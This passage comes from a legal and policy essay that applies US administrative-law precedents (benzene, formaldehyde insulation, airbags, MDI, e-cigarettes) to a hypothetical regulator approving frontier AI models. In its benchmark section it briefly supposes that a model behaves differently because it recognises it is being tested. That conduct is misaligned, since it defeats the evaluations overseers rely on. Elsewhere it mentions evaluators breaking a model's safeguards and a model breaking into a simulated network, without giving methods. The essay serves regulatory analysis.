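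OSHA based the new limit on its general policy for carcinogens. If no one had proved a safe level of exposure, it assumed that every exposure carried some risk and set the limit as low as industry could manage. An industry witness estimated that the lower limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA rejected this estimate but did not offer its own. It expected employers to spend about $266 million on equipment. Based on its figures, about 35,000 workers would have lower exposures.

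In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality of four, pointed out that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". Before tightening the limit, OSHA had to show that exposure at the existing limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant. The second risk is a million times larger, and the plurality left OSHA to decide where between the two a risk becomes significant.

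The plurality did not require scientific certainty. OSHA could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and it could make employers monitor workers exposed to levels below the limit to check whether those assumptions held. A regulator unsure about a model might similarly approve it for a small group of users and monitor how they used it.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting for four justices, accused the plurality of ignoring the statute's plain meaning. He had a fair point about the text, which required OSHA to ensure, as far as feasible, "that no employee will suffer material impairment of health". The fifth vote against the limit came from Justice William Rehnquist, who, according to the Environmental Law Reporter, thought the statute gave OSHA too little guidance. The significant-risk test therefore did not win a majority in that case, although OSHA later used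 it.

OSHA has also used the significant-risk test to explain why it did not act. A U.S. Department of Justice brief describes a later decision not to impose exposure limits for dust in cottonseed oil mills, although medical experts had unanimously recommended health checks for the workers. The Labor Department, which oversees OSHA, found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower limits would reduce. An AI regulator could use similar reasoning to approve a model despite a weak warning sign in its tests.

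The burden of proof matters even more than the threshold. Stevens noted that Congress had sometimes required companies to prove a substance safe but had not done so here. An approval regime would probably require developers to prove their models safe, and the benzene decision would then give little help to a company whose model the regulator refused. It would help much more against an order to withdraw a model, if the statute required the regulator to prove the danger.

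### Too few rats, or the wrong houses?

The Consumer Product Safety Commission did calculate a risk, but it still lost in court. In 1982, after a six-year investigation, it banned a foam insulation from homes and schools. Installers pumped the foam into walls, where it gave off formaldehyde. In an industry laboratory, 240 rats had breathed formaldehyde at an average of 14.3 ppm for six hours a day, five days a week. After two years, 103 of them had nasal cancers. Insulated homes averaged 0.08 ppm over the nine years after installation, roughly 1/180 of the concentration the rats breathed. Using a computer model to extrapolate from the rats to the residents, the Commission estimated that living in such a home for nine years would cause between 0 and 51 extra cancers per million people.

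In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court for several southern states, overturned the ban. It applied the substantial-evidence test, which it considered more demanding than the arbitrary-and-capricious standard in *Ethyl*. The judges objected that the rat study was the only cancer data in the model, though they did not dismiss the study altogether. They wrote that "to make precise estimates, precise data are required," and thought the prediction would have changed drastically if 20 more or 20 fewer rats had developed cancer.

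The court's statistical reasoning is questionable. With 103 cancers among 240 rats, chance would usually move the count by no more than about 15 either way. If risk rose in a straight line with dose, a change of 20 rats would alter the estimate by only about a fifth. Bazelon had warned about this kind of plausible but simplistic judgement. The estimate's more serious weakness was the gap between the two doses, especially because rats at 5.6 and 2.0 ppm had not developed a statistically significant number of cancers.

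The court's criticism of the home measurements was stronger. The Commission wanted to estimate the risk in an average insulated home, but 827 of the 1,164 homes in its data belonged to people who had complained about health problems. It never explained why it had relied on these homes or why it had not measured homes chosen at random. The tests could suggest that the foam raised formaldehyde levels, but they could not show by how much in an average home.

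The industry's evidence did not prove safety either. The industry cited eleven studies, covering 10,000 workers in total, none of which had found a significant excess of cancer. The judges recognized that studies of this size would probably miss a risk of 51 in a million, or about half a case in 10,000 people. The Commission lost because it had to justify the ban. Its case also depended on a separate finding about coughs and sore eyes, which the court considered equally weak. The Commission asked for a rehearing, alleging significant factual and legal errors, but the court refused.

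### An assumption of zero

In the same year the Supreme Court accepted a much bolder-sounding estimate, that nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment once sealed underground. The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume this as one entry in a table of environmental effects that they used for every reactor. The Environmental Law Reporter (1983) quotes one description of the assumption, "a single figure in an entire Table", and another that took it to mean no impact on the human race for at least 250,000 years.

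Judge Bazelon wrote the appeals court's 1982 opinion striking down a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule that told licensing boards to assume no radioactive material would escape from a sealed waste repository. The NRC admitted that it was uncertain about this, but the assumption kept that uncertainty from affecting any licence. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision without dissent in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983).

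The justices relied partly on what the NRC had disclosed. It had explained that water might enter the store after an earthquake, a meteor strike or human digging, and carry radioactive material out. Its staff had estimated how often some of these events would happen. A large enough meteor, for example, would hit a given square kilometre about once in 50 trillion years. The NRC had also used pessimistic figures elsewhere in the table, assuming that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before anyone sealed the store. It also used the zero only for a limited purpose, not to choose a site or approve a design, which the government was considering separately.

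Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that a court "must generally be at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", as opposed to "simple findings of fact". In an AI case, the number of times a model completed a task would be a finding of fact, which a court could check against the logs. The regulator could expect more deference on how criminals would use that ability, since that is a prediction. However, *State Farm*, decided the same year, limited how far an agency could rely on its expertise.

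The law review article *Environmental Decisionmaking* criticises this deference, which it calls "super-deferential", and argues that technical judgements in this field are bound up with ethical choices. The waste rule is a good example, because somebody had to decide how much risk to people in the distant future was acceptable. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, thought the agency should directly confront whether to license reactors at all given the waste problem, though he still accepted the table for the narrow purpose of individual licences.

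An AI regulator will probably want similar shortcuts. It might assume in every case that nobody will steal a model's weights from a developer that meets a given security standard. *Baltimore Gas* suggests that a court would accept this if the regulator described how a theft could happen, explained why it thought one unlikely, and did not rely too heavily on the assumption. But if a model would be plainly unacceptable once stolen, its approval would depend almost entirely on that assumption, and the regulator would need much better evidence for it.

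### Judging a dangerous capability from a few trials

Suppose a statute required the regulator to refuse any model that posed a significant risk of enabling serious cyberattacks. A realistic test is slow and expensive, so evaluators run only 20 trials in which the model tries to break into a simulated company network, and it succeeds in 3.

Under these precedents, 20 attempts could help justify a refusal. The regulator would be safest using them as EPA used its study of two people, to confirm what other evidence already suggested. That other evidence might include the model's record of finding flaws in real software and the views of experts who had watched it work. If the refusal depended on the 20 attempts alone, the developer's lawyers would cite *Gulf South*.

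The regulator would have to acknowledge how little 20 attempts can establish. Three successes give a rate of 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The regulator's decision should state that range. It should also explain how the evaluators chose the network, whether they discarded any attempts, and what help they gave the model, because a model that fails with basic tools may succeed with better ones.

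The regulator should then explain whether the uncertainty affects the result. Even at 3%, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts without being caught would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so 3% might be enough to justify refusal. If the regulator would approve the model at 3% but refuse it at 38%, it would have to explain why it had leaned towards caution. The benzene plurality would allow it to do so if reputable experts supported its assumptions.

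The hardest step is connecting the test to the statute's wording. Breaking into a simulated network harms nobody, and if the evaluators picked an unusually weak one, they would have repeated the mistake of relying on the complaint homes. The regulator would need to explain how the simulation resembled networks that people depend on, who could use the model this way, and how much damage they might do. A policy that no level of hacking ability is safe would fail a significant-risk test for the same reason OSHA's carcinogen policy did.

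In *Ethyl*, the companies relied on a study by one of Ethyl's own scientists of eight children with suspected lead exposure. Six had raised lead levels, but none had unusual amounts of an isotope that would have pointed to dust from the air. The court agreed with EPA that this showed only that those six children had not swallowed such dust. Likewise, if the model had failed all 20 times, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. The regulator could reasonably refuse approval and ask for more tests if the statute required the developer to prove the model safe, but it would have almost no evidence if it had to prove the model dangerous.

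## How closely courts look, 1983 to 2025

In June 1983, less than three weeks after accepting the zero-release assumption for nuclear waste, the Supreme Court struck down another expert agency's decision, this one about car safety. The Court applied the arbitrary-and-capricious standard in both cases. The car safety case became the model for hard-look review, a demanding version of that standard in which a court tests whether the agency considered the important aspects of the problem. Courts have swung between stricter and looser versions ever since, so an AI regulator could not be sure which one it would face.

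### Airbags and belts

US regulators required seat belts in new cars from 1967, but too few people wore them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) turned to airbags and automatic belts, which protect people without their having to do anything. In 1977 the government told carmakers to install one or the other in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all new cars by 1984. NHTSA estimated these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

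NHTSA had assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags. But by 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. Under a new administration, the agency cancelled the requirement because it could not reliably predict that belt use would rise by even 5 percentage points, and it thought the benefit was too doubtful to justify spending $1 billion. Insurance companies sued.

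In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that NHTSA's decision was invalid because the agency had not considered requiring airbags. NHTSA still thought airbags were effective, so if detachable belts did not work, the obvious response was to stop accepting them and require airbags. "Not one sentence" of its explanation discussed that option. Its defenders offered reasons in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but these came too late under the *Chenery* rule. An agency does not have to consider every conceivable alternative, but NHTSA had to consider this one because its own rule already treated airbags as a good way to comply.

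The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. In surveys, drivers of cars with automatic belts had used them more than twice as often as other drivers used ordinary belts. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the cars would not start with the belt undone and their buyers were not typical, and the majority accepted that. But between 20% and 50% of motorists wore belts some of the time, and a detached automatic belt works by itself again once someone reattaches it. NHTSA had not considered whether these motorists would leave the belt attached and so become regular users. The majority held that an agency may act despite serious uncertainty but cannot just cite "substantial uncertainty" as its reason. It must explain the evidence it has and, generally, why it is acting before looking for more.

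Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting on this point, found the explanation adequate. Bolinder (2026) agrees with him in *Dodging Chevron’s Redux*, arguing that courts should strike down only irrational, unexplained or malicious decisions. But the majority had one good answer, that the evidence about inertia came from NHTSA's own studies.

The opinion is also the source of the four failures that courts still look for. An AI regulator could commit each of them:

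- A factor Congress did not intend: it refuses a model partly because the developer has criticised the government.
- A neglected aspect of the problem: it tests a model only through the developer's own app, although business customers will reach the model without the app's filters.
- An explanation at odds with the evidence: it calls the safeguards robust when its own evaluators reported that they broke them repeatedly.
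- An implausible result: it approves one model and refuses another with the same abilities, safeguards and intended users.

The airbag ruling would matter most to a regulator that wanted to withdraw a requirement. For example, a rule might let developers prevent misuse either by filtering requests or by checking customers' identities. If every developer chose filters and the filters proved easy to evade, the regulator could not drop the whole requirement for that reason without first considering mandatory identity checks.

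### Changing position

For almost thirty years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did not treat a single passing swear word on television as indecent. In 2004 it announced that one such word could be indecent, and it later applied the new policy to two awards shows. An appeals court wanted the FCC to show why its reasons for the old policy no longer held.

In *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that an agency changing its policy must show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency owes a fuller explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old policy. The Court applied the same framework in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025) to the FDA's refusal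 to authorize vaping products.

An AI regulator could therefore become stricter as it learned more. If it approved one model and then refused a successor with the same test scores, it would have to acknowledge that it had changed its standard. If it had found a year earlier that a safeguard worked and now believed otherwise, it would also have to explain why.

*Fox* also helps regulators when they lack evidence that nobody can collect. Justice Antonin Scalia distinguished data that an agency can readily obtain, as in the airbag case, from data that it cannot. No one can run a long experiment that deliberately exposes some children to swearing, and a regulator cannot give a dangerous model to criminals and count the attacks. But a regulator can find out whether the model can break into a test network, and *Fox* would be little help if the regulator had not tried.

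### When a test stands in for the world

Agencies often use a simplified model to predict harm they cannot measure directly. The most relevant example concerns MDI, a chemical used to make polyurethane foam. Congress had listed 189 hazardous air pollutants, and EPA had to decide which were "high risk". That label limited how far a factory could offset its emissions of one pollutant by cutting another.

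EPA calculated that an imaginary gas, released at 20°C from a single ten-metre chimney at ten tons a year, would reach a concentration of 5.02 micrograms per cubic metre in the air nearby. It used that figure for every pollutant and compared it with the highest level a person could breathe for 70 years without ill effects. EPA classed a pollutant as high risk if the predicted level was at least ten times the safe one. The safe level for MDI, based on a two-year rat study, was 0.05 micrograms per cubic metre, so the predicted level was about 100 times too high.

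But MDI is a solid at 20°C, hardly evaporates, and usually spreads as fine particles. When the industry pointed this out, EPA replied that factories probably released MDI at higher temperatures and that it "still believes" the model was appropriate. EPA had planned a "reality check" that would have exempted any pollutant if no reporting facility emitted more than ten tons of it a year, but dropped the check because small facilities did not report their emissions. The industry offered evidence that no facility emitted that much MDI, and EPA dismissed it as irrelevant.

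In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994), the D.C. Circuit cancelled the high-risk label. The judges accepted that models simplify, and that an agency need not defend its model afresh for every chemical, even when the fit is imperfect. But a model must bear some rational relationship to what it represents, and nothing in the record connected EPA's imaginary gas with MDI. The judges added that the more inflexibly an agency applies a model, the more closely they will examine its answer to specific evidence of a poor fit. The industry also argued that MDI leaks from many places rather than one chimney, but it lost on that point because it had no specific evidence that MDI was unusual in this respect.

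An AI benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that produces a score, is also a simplified model of the world. A regulator might decide that any AI model that solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises is too dangerous to release. It would not have to prove for each new model that the exercises resemble real attacks. But a developer might show that the solutions had leaked into its training data, so its model was recalling answers, or that every exercise supplied the target's source code, which outside attackers often lack. The regulator would then need to give a substantive answer. It could protect itself by checking the benchmark against more realistic conditions, for example with a second test on a realistic network for any model near the threshold.

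The same reasoning applies to approvals, where a low score means little if the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. A benchmark may also suit some products and not others. The D.C. Circuit (2000) held that an EPA toxicity test was valid for some wastes but not others, and exercises designed for a chatbot could similarly be a poor guide to an agent that works unsupervised for days.

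EPA lost the MDI case on a second ground. It had claimed to be looking for serious health effects such as cancer, but the rat study had found only nasal irritation, which might be reversible. A hacking benchmark can have the same defect. If a model earns most of its score by defacing simulated websites, the score is poor evidence that the model could shut down a power grid.

For ethylene oxide, a gas that can cause cancer, EPA used data on the substance itself. According to the D.C. Circuit (2024), the agency chose data on cancer in exposed populations, built several statistical models from them and used the one that fitted best for its further calculations. A regulator could choose a benchmark threshold similarly, by comparing several tests against what is known about real attacks and explaining its choice.

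### Does close review stop agencies from regulating?

Agencies rarely lose arbitrary-and-capricious challenges in the Supreme Court. The Federalist Society's *Arbitrary and Capricious Review at the Court After FCC v. Prometheus* cites a 2016 article by Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, which found that agencies had won 92% of the 64 such challenges the Court had decided on the merits since its 1982 term. But the Court hears few cases, and win rates leave out any rules that agencies never wrote because they feared a lawsuit.

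Thomas McGarity made the classic argument about that fear in a 1992 article on the "ossification" of rulemaking. He argued that agencies protect themselves by commissioning extra studies and writing longer explanations, so rules take years. Agencies are then reluctant to reopen a rule they have put so much work into, and where they can, they use informal guidance or decide single cases instead of making rules. McGarity blamed judges, but also the White House and Congress, which had both added analyses that agencies must complete.

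Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst had found something similar at NHTSA in their 1990 history of the agency, *The Struggle for Auto Safety*. The agency began by writing ambitious standards for new cars. After several defeats in court, it moved towards recalling cars with defects. Judges almost always supported the recalls, but Mashaw and Harfst argued that recalls did much less for safety. One early defeat is especially relevant to benchmarks. In 1972 an appeals court accepted the case for automatic protection but delayed the standard because NHTSA had not specified its crash-test dummy precisely enough to give objective results.

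The most cited example of ossification is asbestos. EPA spent ten years and reviewed more than a hundred studies before it banned almost all asbestos products in 1989. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. In 1991, the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* because EPA had not properly considered measures short of a ban, or whether substitutes were dangerous too. Brakes without asbestos, for example, might cause more crashes. By EPA's figures, banning asbestos pipe would cost $43 million to $76 million for each life saved.

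EPA did not ban another existing chemical under that part of the law for more than 25 years. But much of the blame belongs to the statute, which required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" way of removing an "unreasonable risk". Judges who enforced that requirement were applying more than a general duty to give reasons. Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement in 2016, and in 2024 EPA banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies still imported.

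Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the ossification argument on a much larger number of rules. In a 2010 article, they compared how long agencies across the federal government took to finish rules under different procedural requirements. They found that agencies could issue many rules fairly quickly, and that some requirements were associated with faster completion. In 2012 they examined the Department of the Interior's rules from 1950 to 1990, which included the rise of hard-look review, and again found little sign of serious ossification. Richard Pierce, an administrative law professor, replied that few of the Interior rules were costly or controversial enough for the argument to apply.

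Pierce argues persuasively that we cannot learn much about the asbestos ban from a count dominated by routine rules. But the case studies have the opposite weakness, because scholars chose rules that had run into trouble. Even the airbag story fits the argument badly. The standard went through about 60 rulemaking notices, largely because successive administrations reversed each other and Congress banned a device that stopped cars from starting. The *State Farm* ruling then rescued the policy, which shows that close review slows deregulation too. The government ordered automatic protection again in 1984, and Congress required airbags in 1991.

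A rule setting the threshold for approving frontier models would be costly and controversial, so ossification is a real risk for AI. Its effects would depend on what happens when the regulator doesn't act. When NHTSA failed to finish a rule, carmakers went on selling cars without the new protection. Under an approval regime, a model would stay off the market while the regulator hesitated over the application, and the harm would fall on the developer. More of the harm would fall on the public if the regulator could not update an old threshold that let dangerous models through.

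### Mixed signals since 2021

Recent Supreme Court decisions differ in how closely they examine an agency's reasons. *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) concerned the FCC's decision to loosen its limits on who may own several broadcasters or newspapers. For seventeen years an appeals court had blocked changes to the ownership rules, largely because it wanted better evidence of how they would affect ownership by women and minorities. The FCC had repeatedly asked the public for data, received very little, and concluded from this that the effect would be minimal.

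The justices unanimously upheld the FCC. *Returning to Agency Deference in Communications Law* (The Regulatory Review, 2021) explains that they held the decision fell within a "zone of reasonableness" and the FCC did not have to obtain further empirical data. An AI regulator that had asked developers and outside researchers for evidence about a risk could likewise act even if it received little. Asking matters because NHTSA had failed to justify not doing so.

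Three years later the Court was much less forgiving. EPA had drawn up a single plan for 23 states to cut the ozone pollution that drifted across their borders. It chose the pollution controls by finding the point at which more spending in those states would bring little further improvement. Commenters warned that some states might drop out and that EPA would then need to redo its analysis. EPA responded by adding a clause that kept the plan in force for whichever states remained. After court orders in other cases, 12 of the 23 states dropped out. Those 12 accounted for more than 70% of the emissions that EPA had planned to address.

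In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), five Supreme Court justices suspended EPA's plan to reduce ozone pollution across state lines for the challengers while the case continued, because EPA had not adequately explained whether its emissions limits would still be justified if the plan covered fewer states. The majority accepted that EPA had noticed the problem, but wrote that "awareness is not itself an explanation". It also refused to consider a fuller explanation that EPA issued after oral argument. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought that EPA's method did not appear to depend on the number of states. If she was right, EPA lost because it failed to answer an objection it could have answered easily.

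An AI approval could fail in the same way. A regulator might approve a model on the assumption that all five cloud companies offering it would screen their customers. A commenter might then ask what would happen if two of them stopped. The regulator would need to do more than reply that the approval would remain in force.

In 2025 the Court moved back towards deference. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah, and an appeals court faulted it for not studying the effects of oil drilling and refining elsewhere. According to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), all eight justices who took part ruled for the board. The five-justice majority opinion, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025), summed up the principle for such cases as "deference".

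The case arose under the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes agencies study environmental effects but does not forbid harmful projects. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) argues that the usual deference should still apply when a challenger claims that an agency ignored relevant factors or explained its decision badly. An AI regulator applying a safety test should not count on more deference than that.

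These decisions can be reconciled. The FCC and the railway board addressed the disputed question and made a judgement about it, while EPA left it unanswered. On this reading, a regulator can rarely ignore a serious objection, but it has a good deal of freedom in how it answers.

### Who decides what "unreasonable risk" means?

Courts treat the meaning of a statute separately from an agency's factual findings, predictions and policy choices. For forty years, under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. *Loper Bright* ended that, although judges may still give weight to the agency's view. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that policy choices Congress left to an agency remain under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. CAELP's *Administrative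 Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) makes the same point about findings of fact.

In the MDI case, the statute referred to "high risks of adverse public health effects", which most readers would take to involve likelihood. EPA read the phrase as referring to how serious the effect was, however unlikely. The judges said this was not the most natural reading but accepted it under *Chevron*, whereas today they would have to decide for themselves what the phrase means.

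If a statute told an AI regulator to refuse any model that posed an "unreasonable risk", a court would decide whether the regulator could weigh a model's benefits and whether the phrase covered harm from people who had removed the safeguards. The regulator would still decide how often the model succeeded in tests and how many attackers were likely to use it, and would have the ordinary duty to explain those findings.

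Applying the phrase to a particular model is partly a question of law and partly a question of fact. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Loper Bright* did not reject two decisions from the 1940s in which the Court had deferred to agencies on this kind of question. In one, a labour board had decided that newspaper sellers were "employees". In *Loper Bright*, the Court said that applying the term in these cases was closely tied to finding the facts. A regulator could argue that the same is true of judging whether a particular model's risk is unreasonable, but it could not be confident of winning.

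Congress could settle much of this in advance. It could define "unreasonable risk" in the statute, as it partly did in 2016 when it told EPA to ignore costs in deciding whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. Or it could expressly authorise the regulator to define the phrase by rule. A court would then check that the definition stayed within the limits Congress had set and that the regulator had reasoned adequately. Without either provision, developers would have a strong incentive to present disagreements about test results as disagreements about what the statute means, because courts would give the regulator's expertise much less weight on the statute's meaning.

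## Licences for risky products, 1962 to 2026

Medicines, e-cigarettes, pesticides and nuclear reactors are the closest US precedents for approving a frontier model, because a company needs federal permission for each product. Congress has usually set the test for licensing dangerous products in terms about as vague as "unreasonable risk". It has been clearer about who has the burden of proof, and sometimes about what evidence is enough.

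| Product | What the applicant must show | Evidence the law names |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | It is safe, and it works for its stated use | Adequate safety tests, and "adequate and well-controlled investigations" of whether it works |
| E-cigarette | Selling it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health" | Well-controlled investigations where appropriate, or other valid evidence that the agency finds sufficient |
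| Pesticide (conditional approval of an added use) | It will not significantly increase the risk of unreasonable harm to the environment | "Satisfactory data" |
| Nuclear reactor | It will give adequate protection to public health and safety | Technical information that the agency specifies |

In each regime the agency can refuse an application because the evidence is too weak, without proving that the product is dangerous. OSHA lacked this advantage when it regulated benzene.

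### Medicines and a standard fixed in advance

From 1938, companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress also made them show that it worked, with "substantial evidence". For drugs, Congress defined that phrase more strictly than usual, as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect.

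The FDA had to apply the new test to about 4,000 drugs already on the market, and expert panels found most of the makers' claims unproven. In 1969 the FDA published a definition of a well-controlled investigation, but a federal judge in Delaware blocked it because the agency had not taken public comments. The FDA took comments and reissued the definition in May 1970. Its requirements included a comparison group, a clear plan and steps to reduce bias. The same judge upheld this version in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (Latchum, 1970).

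The FDA then used the definition to withdraw approval from drugs without holding hearings. One was Lutrexin, which its maker, Hynson, sold to prevent premature labour. An appeals court ruled for Hynson because, as the D.C. Circuit later summarised the ruling (1975), the proof needed for a hearing "is less than that required to prove effectiveness".

In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), the Supreme Court let the FDA refuse a hearing when a company's evidence plainly failed the published standard. Doctors' sincere belief in a drug was not enough. Hynson got its hearing because its studies did not fail so plainly. The Court also warned that the FDA could not refuse a hearing this way if its regulations were too imprecise for it to judge an application on its face. In *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*, an appeals court later returned to that warning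 when it considered rules that used broad phrases such as "adequate tests" without defining them.

The same trade-off would arise for frontier models. If a rule required two independent teams to attack a model's safeguards for a stated number of hours, the regulator could reject an application that reported only one team's work. If the rule required only "adequate testing", the regulator would have to argue in every case about whether the testing was adequate.

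But the FDA could write a precise rule because scientists already broadly agreed on what a controlled trial was. They agree much less on how to test a frontier model, so a precise rule might lock in a poor method. The 1970 regulations reduced that danger by letting companies ask the FDA to waive a criterion that did not suit their study, and an AI rule should probably allow similar waivers.

### E-cigarettes and shifting demands

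E-cigarettes reached the US market before the FDA had power over them. When the agency extended its tobacco rules to them in 2016, nearly all the products on sale needed its permission to be sold legally. It held off enforcement while companies prepared applications. Paediatricians sued over the delay, and a court set a deadline of September 9, 2020. More than 500 companies applied for permission to sell over 6.5 million products.

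The FDA had told e-cigarette makers that they did not necessarily need new clinical studies. It would consider literature reviews, for example, though it called these "a less robust form of support". In August 2021 it began refusing flavoured products, and its first wave of refusals covered about 1.2 million products from 320 companies. The FDA wanted a randomised trial, a study that followed the same people over time, or other robust evidence that sweet flavours helped adult smokers more than tobacco flavour did. It thought only such a benefit could outweigh the risk of attracting teenagers.

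Two of the refused companies, Triton and Vapetasia, made liquids with names such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry". They and similar companies jointly paid for a literature review, which found too little evidence to tell whether flavours helped people stop smoking. Vapetasia also submitted a survey in which about 83% of respondents credited e-cigarettes with helping them quit, but the FDA found that the survey was not adequately tied to Vapetasia's own products. The companies complained that the FDA had raised its demands after they applied, and the full Fifth Circuit agreed.

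In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It applied the framework from *FCC v. Fox*, under which a court first decides whether the agency changed its position. The FDA had never promised to accept any particular study, and the comparison with tobacco flavour followed naturally from its earlier warnings about flavours and young people. The companies had themselves tried to make that comparison in their applications.

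An internal FDA memo from July 2021 called the lack of a trial or long-term study a "fatal flaw". The agency replaced it in August with a more flexible memo, then rescinded that one eight days later, just before refusing these applications. The Court accepted the FDA's assurance that it had relied on neither memo, because the companies had not made the strong showing of bad faith required to question that assurance.

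Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the opinion, described an agency that was "feeling its way toward a final stance" and would not say precisely what applicants had to provide. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that this description was unfair and that the FDA had reasonably left companies some flexibility. Whichever justice is right, the decision gives applicants little protection from vague guidance. An agency that commits itself to nothing can hardly contradict itself later, so *Wages* may give regulators a reason to be unclear.

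This would be a serious problem for an AI developer, which cannot easily redo months of testing after learning that the regulator wanted a different kind of test. By then the model may be out of date. The companies also had a constitutional argument about fair notice, but the Court did not decide it.

### The unread plans

The FDA did less well on its handling of companies' marketing plans. It had called these plans "critical" to its review, because measures such as age checks might keep the products away from teenagers. Then, "for the sake of efficiency", it did not evaluate the two companies' plans, explaining that no plan it had seen had reduced the risk enough.

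By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the FDA no longer disputed that this was an error. It argued that the error was harmless because it had later read very similar plans from other companies and refused those companies too. The Fifth Circuit had thought an error could be harmless only if the law required the agency to reach the same result. The Supreme Court found this too strict, because sending a case back may be pointless if, for instance, only one of an agency's many findings is unsound. But the Court suspected that the FDA's test was too generous, and noted that the agency had cited no earlier case in which later refusals made an error like this harmless. It told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider the question, with what The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) calls "little additional guidance".

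The equivalent for a frontier model might be a developer's plan to monitor users and block those who misuse it. A regulator that asked for such a plan and never read it would be in a worse position than the FDA, which had millions of products to review, because only a few companies make frontier models. The regulator could avoid the problem by stating in advance that monitoring plans would not count.

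### Should the standard have been a rule?

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the FDA should have sought public comment before demanding comparisons with tobacco-flavoured products. Within weeks, the Court sent another case, involving five e-cigarette makers, back to the Fifth Circuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Send Vaping Case Back to Fifth Circuit After FDA Win* (2025). In June 2025, Triton and Vapetasia asked the full Fifth Circuit to hear argument on both the public comment question and the unread plans, as Mealey's reported in *E-Liquid Companies Prepare New FDA Challenge After Partial High Court Loss* (2025).

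Appeals courts have since given conflicting answers. In June 2026, a Fifth Circuit panel upheld the FDA's refusal of menthol products (LAW.co, *VDX Distro v. FDA*, 2026). It held that the comparison was a method for applying the tobacco statute's public-health test, not a "tobacco product standard", which the statute lets the FDA adopt only after taking comments. The panel did not decide whether the APA also required comments.

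Eight weeks later, in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), another Fifth Circuit panel held that the comparison did require notice-and-comment rulemaking. The panel reasoned that the FDA applied it to an unlimited class of future applicants and left its reviewers no real discretion. The agency had also adopted its menthol policy in internal memos "behind closed doors". The Ninth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion nine days earlier, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026).

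The panel in *NicQuid* relied heavily on the FDA's record of refusing more than a million flavoured products and authorising only 45 e-cigarette products of any kind. A fixed rule could explain those numbers, but so could weak evidence from nearly every company, and many companies had shared the same literature review. The FDA also maintained, as recorded in *VDX*, that it had worked out its approach to menthol while assessing one company's applications.

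The panel went further and doubted that an agency could ever create a binding standard while deciding applications informally, as the FDA does. This doubt is hard to reconcile with the second *Chenery* decision, which let agencies develop standards case by case, although the panel noted that the decision justified this mainly for new or varied problems. If other courts adopted the panel's view, a regulator would have to set binding requirements for frontier models in a rule rather than develop them through decisions on individual models.

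Even if the Ninth Circuit is right, a regulator's safest course is to take public comments on its main evidence requirements before the first application arrives. The FDA needed only a few months to do this for drug trials in 1970. But it did not finish its general rule on tobacco applications until October 2021, weeks after it had begun refusing applications for e-cigarettes.

NicQuid's victory also shows how little a refused applicant may gain by winning in court. The company applied in 2020 and the FDA refused it in May 2024, although the statute allows 180 days for a decision. In August 2026 the court cancelled the refusal but did not authorise the products. According to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*, subsidiaries of two large tobacco companies are now challenging the FDA's rule because reviews run so far past the deadline.

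### A pesticide approved too easily

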